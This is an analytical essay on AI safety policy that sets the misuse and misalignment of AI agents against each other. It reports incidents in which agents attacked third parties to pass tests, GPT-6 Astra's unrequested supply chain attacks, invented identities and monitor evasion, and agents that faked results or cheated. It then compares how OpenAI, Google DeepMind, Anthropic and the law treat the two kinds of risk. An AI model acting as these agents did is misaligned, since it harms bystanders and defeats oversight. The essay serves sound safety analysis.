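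METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't investigate whether the agents in the incident would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances. The incident therefore shows that hundreds of agents will harm a third party to pass a test, but not how much harm they would accept.

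### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

The UK AI Security Institute also had a smaller incident in late July. In 10 of 122 test runs, it found 19 cases in which an agent had acted outside the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. Most of the cases came from one agent's sustained activity, so they are much weaker evidence of a general tendency than 19 separate incidents would be.

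In September the institute looked for similar behaviour in a simulation, where no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply chain attack on software outside the scope of its task. (In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, and so reaches everyone who uses it.)

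| Model | Runs with a completed, unrequested attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Astra also invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, so AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

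Astra attacked most often, even though it often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is therefore a useful safeguard only if someone is there to refuse.

The 29.2% rate does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The standard product has safeguards against it, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI also designed the test with knowledge of earlier incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model proposed the unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something drastic.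 The comparison between models is more informative than the rates, assuming all three faced the same conditions.

Milder forms of the same tendency are common. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating (pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means) has attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

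### What a malicious operator's agent might do beyond its orders

None of these agents had a malicious operator, but there is little reason to expect agents to stay within their orders just because the orders are malicious. An agent looking for any way to reach its goal could attack people whom its operator never meant to harm. Even a low rate of such attacks would matter to an operator who runs many agents. If each run independently had Astra's 29.2% chance of an extra attack, the chance of at least one in ten runs would be about 97% (1 − 0.708¹⁰). At Sol's 6.3%, it would be about 48%. The real rates are unknown, and runs on similar tasks are probably not independent.

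This weakens the assumption, made in many misuse cases, that an attacker's aims limit the damage. Developers describe attackers partly by what they want, and a thief who wants money from one company probably has no interest in disrupting thousands. But if the thief's agent reaches that company by tampering with software that thousands of others use, the thief's aims no longer limit the damage. A test that records only whether the agent reached its assigned target would miss this, so evaluators should also record whom else the agent attacked on the way.

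An agent that goes beyond its orders can also harm its operator. It may report false successes, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign, or expose the operator's files, as the agent in Unit 42's case did. The operator might also lose control of the agent's goals. At Hugging Face, agents took on goals from other agents without consistently distrusting them, and a criminal's agents might do the same with instructions planted by a rival or a defender. Misalignment therefore makes a criminal's agent both less dependable and more dangerous to bystanders, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

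The breadth of the orders also matters. If an operator says "get in however you can", tampering with a supplier's software is within the orders, and the act that counted as misalignment in AISI's simulation becomes ordinary misuse. Training the model to keep strictly to its authorised scope would help with AISI's problem but do nothing against an operator who authorises everything. It might even give an operator who wants a quiet, narrow attack a more disciplined agent. A model that refuses to harm third parties whoever is asking, like the few agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, would be safer in both situations, at least until someone retrains it.

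### Who wanted the harm, who chose the means and who could have stopped it

Much of the disagreement arises because "misuse" and "misalignment" each answer several questions at once. When a person gets attack instructions from a chatbot and follows them, that person wants the harm, chooses most of the means and can stop at any point. In the standard story of a rogue AI system, the system wants the harm and chooses the means, and only other people can stop it. Delegation gives a different combination:

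| Case | Who wanted the harm | Who chose the means | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, autumn 2026 | The operator | Mostly the agents | The operator, the shops, and possibly the companies that supplied the servers |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody at OpenAI; the agents accepted it as a means to a better score | The agents | Mainly OpenAI |
| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | Nobody at AISI; Astra accepted it as a means | Astra | AISI, by refusing permission or leaving the classifiers on |
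| A criminal's agent that attacks an extra victim | The operator wanted a different harm | The agent | The operator, if watching; the model's provider, if it hosts the model |
| Grace's business software | Nobody at first; Bob accepted it | The AI systems | Bob, the makers and legislators |

The terms "misuse" and "misalignment" are mainly useful for identifying who wanted the harm. Criminal penalties, identity checks and refusals are worth having if a person wanted it. If no person did, the developer has to find out what training taught the model to pursue. Shah and colleagues' division works well for this, although it needs a way to describe agents that accept a harm without seeking it.

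Which capabilities an evaluator needs to test depends on who chooses the means. If the agent chooses them, the evaluator needs evidence about what the agent can do autonomously, whether the harmful goal came from a user or from the agent itself. Ngo is right that misuse and misalignment look alike in this respect.

Who could have stopped the harm depends heavily on how people access the model. A developer that hosts the model can cut off a customer or shut the model down, but it can't do either once the weights are public. Mathur quotes AISI on the obstacles a capable model still faces in a real attack: the provider's safeguards and monitoring, the difficulty of getting into the network, and a security team that may notice the attack. A criminal who runs an open model privately faces only the last two, and so does a rogue copy of that model.

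A developer could therefore keep one body of evidence about what a model can do when it works alone, and use it in separate arguments about misuse and misalignment. The misuse argument would add evidence about who the attackers are, what they can supply and what might deter them. The misalignment argument would add evidence about what the model tends to do unasked and what access it has inside the company. Assessing a delegated attack in which the agent exceeds its orders requires both kinds of added evidence, because the operator supplies the resources and the agent's own tendencies determine who else gets hurt.

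## How developers and laws treat the two routes to harm

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it argued that its safeguards were good enough. It couldn't argue that the model was too weak for serious misuse, because it had just rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* starts from that single capability finding and describes two pathways to severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved.

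OpenAI counters malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to detect such requests, and finding and disrupting abusive accounts. It also restricts access to the most advanced cyber features, starting with a small group of testers. To prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself, OpenAI trains it to stay within its authorised scope and runs monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop it. Unauthorised actions are also a risk inside the company, since a misaligned model could do damage before anyone outside has used it.

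### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a decoy instead of doing the assigned exercise | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

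The first row is about malicious users and the others are about unauthorised actions. The 91.5% is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the jailbreaks. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card that in tests of this kind, other models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise its attackers.

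An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers, which these tests leave out. Delegation may help the defence, because there are many chances for safeguards to interrupt an agent that works for a day.

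For the decoy test, OpenAI planted a second flag in the software around each of the hardest exercises from ExploitGym. Its agents had been working on ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face. Astra never tried to get the planted flag, though it solved the assigned exercise only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI reports that it penalised cheating during training but did not build training exercises to resemble this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra also avoids cheating in new situations.

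This evidence is limited, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the test used only two planted services. Even zero attacks in 100 independent runs would be compatible with a true attack rate of about 3%. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, by contrast, Astra completed unrequested supply chain attacks far more often than Sol did. The set-ups were too different for either result to refute the other. A model may have learned to leave a test's own systems alone and still attack other people's software when the attack appears to be permitted. A developer who wants to show that a model won't take unauthorised actions therefore needs tests in many settings, preferably including some designed by others.

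Some safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved no malicious user. The safeguards were off at the time as part of the test procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

Others work on only one. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may get to review the action before the agent continues. That is sensible when an honest person's agent has gone astray. In a delegated attack the reviewer is the attacker, so this check gives no protection and OpenAI has to rely on its misuse safeguards. (Tasks that run through OpenAI's programming interface simply stop.)

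OpenAI also reports in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI discusses this mainly as a problem for detecting misalignment. But Astra was following instructions when it evaded the monitors, and a malicious operator could try giving it the same instructions.

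### Where OpenAI puts evidence about autonomy

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists claims that could support releasing a dangerous model. The company could address the risk from malicious users by claiming that they can't get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It could address the risk from a misaligned model by claiming that the model has good values, that it follows instructions which rule out the harm, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or that it lacks the access it would need. It could also claim that the model can't carry out the harm autonomously.

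That last claim appears only on the misalignment list, though it would be just as useful against an operator who hands over a goal and leaves. OpenAI does consider autonomy in misuse earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous. Its cyber thresholds include attacks without human help, so the two routes share a capability test for cyberattacks. They share much less in biology, where the High threshold concerns help to novices and work without human help appears only at Critical, as one of two ways to meet that threshold.

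The framework also has a category called "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A malicious operator could exploit this ability as easily as a misaligned model could. Yet OpenAI planned to require a report on safeguards against misalignment but not one on safeguards against misuse. By contrast, it defined the danger of self-replication as the same whether a model does it "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

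A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but called the proposed safeguards against it inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The objection still applies to OpenAI's announcement of Astra's safeguards, which reports a 91.5% refusal rate but does not state what rate would have been too low.

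### When the operator has the weights

OpenAI can make this argument for Astra because it runs the model on its own servers. If a malicious operator had the weights, most of the claims would fail:

| Claim | With the weights in a malicious operator's hands |
|---|---|
| Users can't get the capability out of the model | Further training can remove refusals, though it may be harder to restore knowledge that the model never had |
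| Monitors catch harmful use | The operator runs the model privately |
| Only trustworthy people have access | An untrustworthy person has it |
| The model has good values | The operator can try to train them away |
| The model follows instructions that rule out harm | The operator writes the instructions |
| People and AI systems oversee the model | The operator decides what oversight there is |
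| The model lacks the access it would need | The operator supplies it |
| The model can't cause the harm autonomously | This can still hold, if the tests included fine-tuning |

This comparison is an inference from OpenAI's list, but the company's testing rules are consistent with it. Under those rules, evaluators should fine-tune a model before measuring its abilities if its weights will become public, and releasing the weights can make earlier safety reports inapplicable. Even the defence in the last row is only partial, because it doesn't cover an operator who helps the agent get past its mistakes. Stealing the weights would have the same effect as publishing them, which is one reason OpenAI now encrypts the stored copies of Astra.

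A developer that can't claim its model is unable to cause serious harm might still argue that releasing the weights adds little danger because comparable models are already available. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

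This argument is about who is responsible for the danger and doesn't show that the danger is small. If every developer points to somebody else's model, nobody has to show that any model is safe. The argument also leaves out cost, since a new open model that halves the price of each attempt would help an attacker with a thousand targets even if it had no new abilities.

### Google DeepMind's change of approach

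OpenAI mostly treated long-range autonomy as a misalignment problem, but Google DeepMind (2024) had first treated autonomy as a misuse problem. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that can acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The stated concern was what such a model could do "if misused or supported by well-equipped bad actors". The framework listed misaligned AI only as a topic for later versions.

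That version also had separate levels for the two kinds of cyber danger. A model reached "cyber autonomy" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. It reached "cyber enablement" if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. Google DeepMind argued for the first level on the grounds that people with little expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but automation would make these attacks much cheaper and possible at scale. The 2026 campaign against online shops fits this description well, and a test of whether the model made its user a more skilled hacker would not have measured that danger.

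The separate autonomy level seems to have disappeared since then. By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was describing Google DeepMind's cyber threshold in terms of uplift, and the April 2026 version has a single cyber heading among its misuse levels. General autonomy no longer has its own category either. Google DeepMind now treats agency as one of several "cross-cutting capabilities" that evaluators consider when assessing any of the risks.

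Meanwhile, Google DeepMind expanded the coverage of misalignment in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In February 2025 it added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's (Google DeepMind, 2025). By that September the framework covered three kinds of risk, each with its own thresholds and remedies: misuse, misalignment, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In April 2026 the company merged the last two. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement, particularly because it tracks some risks before they become critical and sets a higher security standard for misuse.

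The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats the two routes separately when judging whether a risk is acceptable. For misuse, the company considers how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar harm has happened before. The framework requires this assessment only for release outside the company. For AI research and misalignment, the company considers the model's own tendencies, and the assessment also covers high-risk internal use. The framework notes, however, that protecting the weights from theft generally helps with both routes.

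The testing standards differ too. Outsiders may work much harder than Google DeepMind to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, so the company's evaluators have to allow for abilities they missed. The company doesn't expect this with AI research, because no outsider is likely to put much more effort into that than it does, so it can use its own experience of how much the model speeds up the work as evidence. Tests for delegated attacks need the allowance for missed abilities, since criminals may put far more work into their agents than evaluators do.

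Google DeepMind still uses an inability argument to accept models that reach none of its thresholds, on the grounds that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. Whether this argument covers delegated misuse depends on how evaluators understand uplift. The framework describes cyber risk as models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack". An agent that does all the work for its operator is assisting in one sense, but a test that only compares people's performance with and without advice won't measure that kind of assistance.

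### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

In explaining *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic referred to the change from chatbots to agents. Models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote the first version in 2023, but by 2026 they could use computers and take a series of actions on their own. Anthropic observed that each new ability had brought new risks.

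Under the previous version, misuse and misalignment had largely separate capability tests. A model that could help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed safeguards against misuse. A model that could automate AI research, a threshold called AI R&D-4, could require a written argument about misalignment. That threshold was a poor trigger for delegated misuse, because an agent may be able to run a cyberattack for an operator long before it can do an AI researcher's job.

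Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the research threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's update log that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but only through assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for any future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it did so for Opus 4.6. Something similar had happened in 2025 with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons.

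Since version 3, Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports that quantify the danger across all its deployed models. An April update allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, to request outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. A report covering many risks could use the same autonomy tests as evidence on both misuse and misalignment, but Anthropic's summary of the changes doesn't mention sharing evidence between the two.

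### How the legal categories overlap

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has four categories of risk: cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU Code also lists cyber offence and loss of control separately.

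OpenAI's categories roughly follow the familiar division between misuse and misalignment. It describes cyber offence as enabling large attacks, either by making them easier for malicious people or by increasing what an operation can achieve, for example through automation. Loss of control means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but OpenAI also includes cases where a model, acting autonomously, does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

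That description applies regardless of who wanted the crime. JadePuffer's agent demanded a ransom from a victim its operator had picked, which looks like extortion through autonomous conduct even though the agent did roughly what its operator wanted. On this reading, the attack belongs under both cyber offence and loss of control. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only models that people can't direct or stop, so it excludes an agent that follows its operator's instructions.

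California's definition of catastrophic risk seems closer to the broad reading, since it appears to cover serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, whoever set the goal. The classification would then depend on how closely someone supervised the agent. GTG-1002's operators approved the main stages of their campaign, while the hacker who attacked online shops apparently left nearly everything to the agents. Both had malicious aims, but only the hacker's agents clearly lacked oversight. Oversight normally protects people from an AI system, but an attacker's oversight may only make the attack more likely to succeed.

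OpenAI's legal framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's bar is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer could have good evidence that a model can't cause harm on the larger scale and still be unable to rule out harm on the smaller one.

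Delegation makes it harder to decide what counts as a single incident. Suppose agents working from one instruction break into 200 companies and cause $6 million of damage at each. If the campaign counts as one incident, the total of $1.2 billion exceeds the limit, but each break-in alone falls far below it.

This framework's capability levels for cyber offence and loss of control overlap only partly. The highest level for cyber offence repeats both conditions for Critical, including the ability to carry out an entire attack from a high-level goal. The levels for loss of control combine the ability to do long, complex tasks with the ability to deceive and avoid detection. Tests of long tasks are therefore relevant to both. A model that could run a day-long attack but was bad at hiding from monitors could reach the top cyber level without reaching the upper levels for loss of control. OpenAI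 calls these upper levels exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

All this is one company's account of its duties, and a regulator or court could draw the lines elsewhere.

### A safety case with two hazards

Developers who want to cover misuse and misalignment in one argument have few examples to follow. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch one in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It starts from the claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and considers two ways the claim could be false. The model might be able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might be deceptively aligned. For each, the developer argues that it has controlled the danger during development, at deployment and afterwards, and supplies evidence for every stage.

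The sketch accompanies a broader criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, including those by Clymer, Buhl, Goemans and their colleagues. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers call a finished model safe because they can't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at its engines are only one part of the case for its safety. This criticism is serious for inability arguments, which rely almost entirely on tests of the finished model. But an inability argument is meant to hold even if the developer was careless, so the two approaches are suited to somewhat different questions.

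They also object to splitting a safety case into parts, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same reasoning counts against fully separate cases for misuse and misalignment. In one of their examples, a developer who trains a model on human feedback to reduce the danger from weapons knowledge may have to accept that the model becomes more likely to flatter its users. Safety engineers record dangers like these, and the measures against them, in a hazard log. With a single log for both routes, a developer would have to record that training for obedience can reduce the danger of misalignment while making the model more useful to a criminal.

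Feakins and colleagues point to a British principle for deciding how much safety is enough, which holds that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to explain why it could not reasonably have raised its refusal rate above 91.5%. The principle gives no fixed number and is difficult to apply when the possible harm is extinction.

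The sketch covers the two dangers separately but not how they might combine. An operator's agent that attacks people it was never told to attack would fit neither branch. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. These definitions suggest a way to extend their argument. A developer could treat the ability to carry out a long attack unaided as the hazard. An operator's order and the model's own unauthorised decision would then be two events that could turn it into harm. The same autonomy tests would show whether the hazard exists. If it does, the developer would need controls for each event and for cases where both happen in one attack.

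Their approach offers less for models with public weights, because the developer loses most of its control at deployment and nearly all afterwards. The remaining safeguards are mainly those applied during development, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Excluding such material may work for some knowledge about weapons, but it is much less promising for cyberattacks because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, attackers and defenders need the same ability to find flaws.
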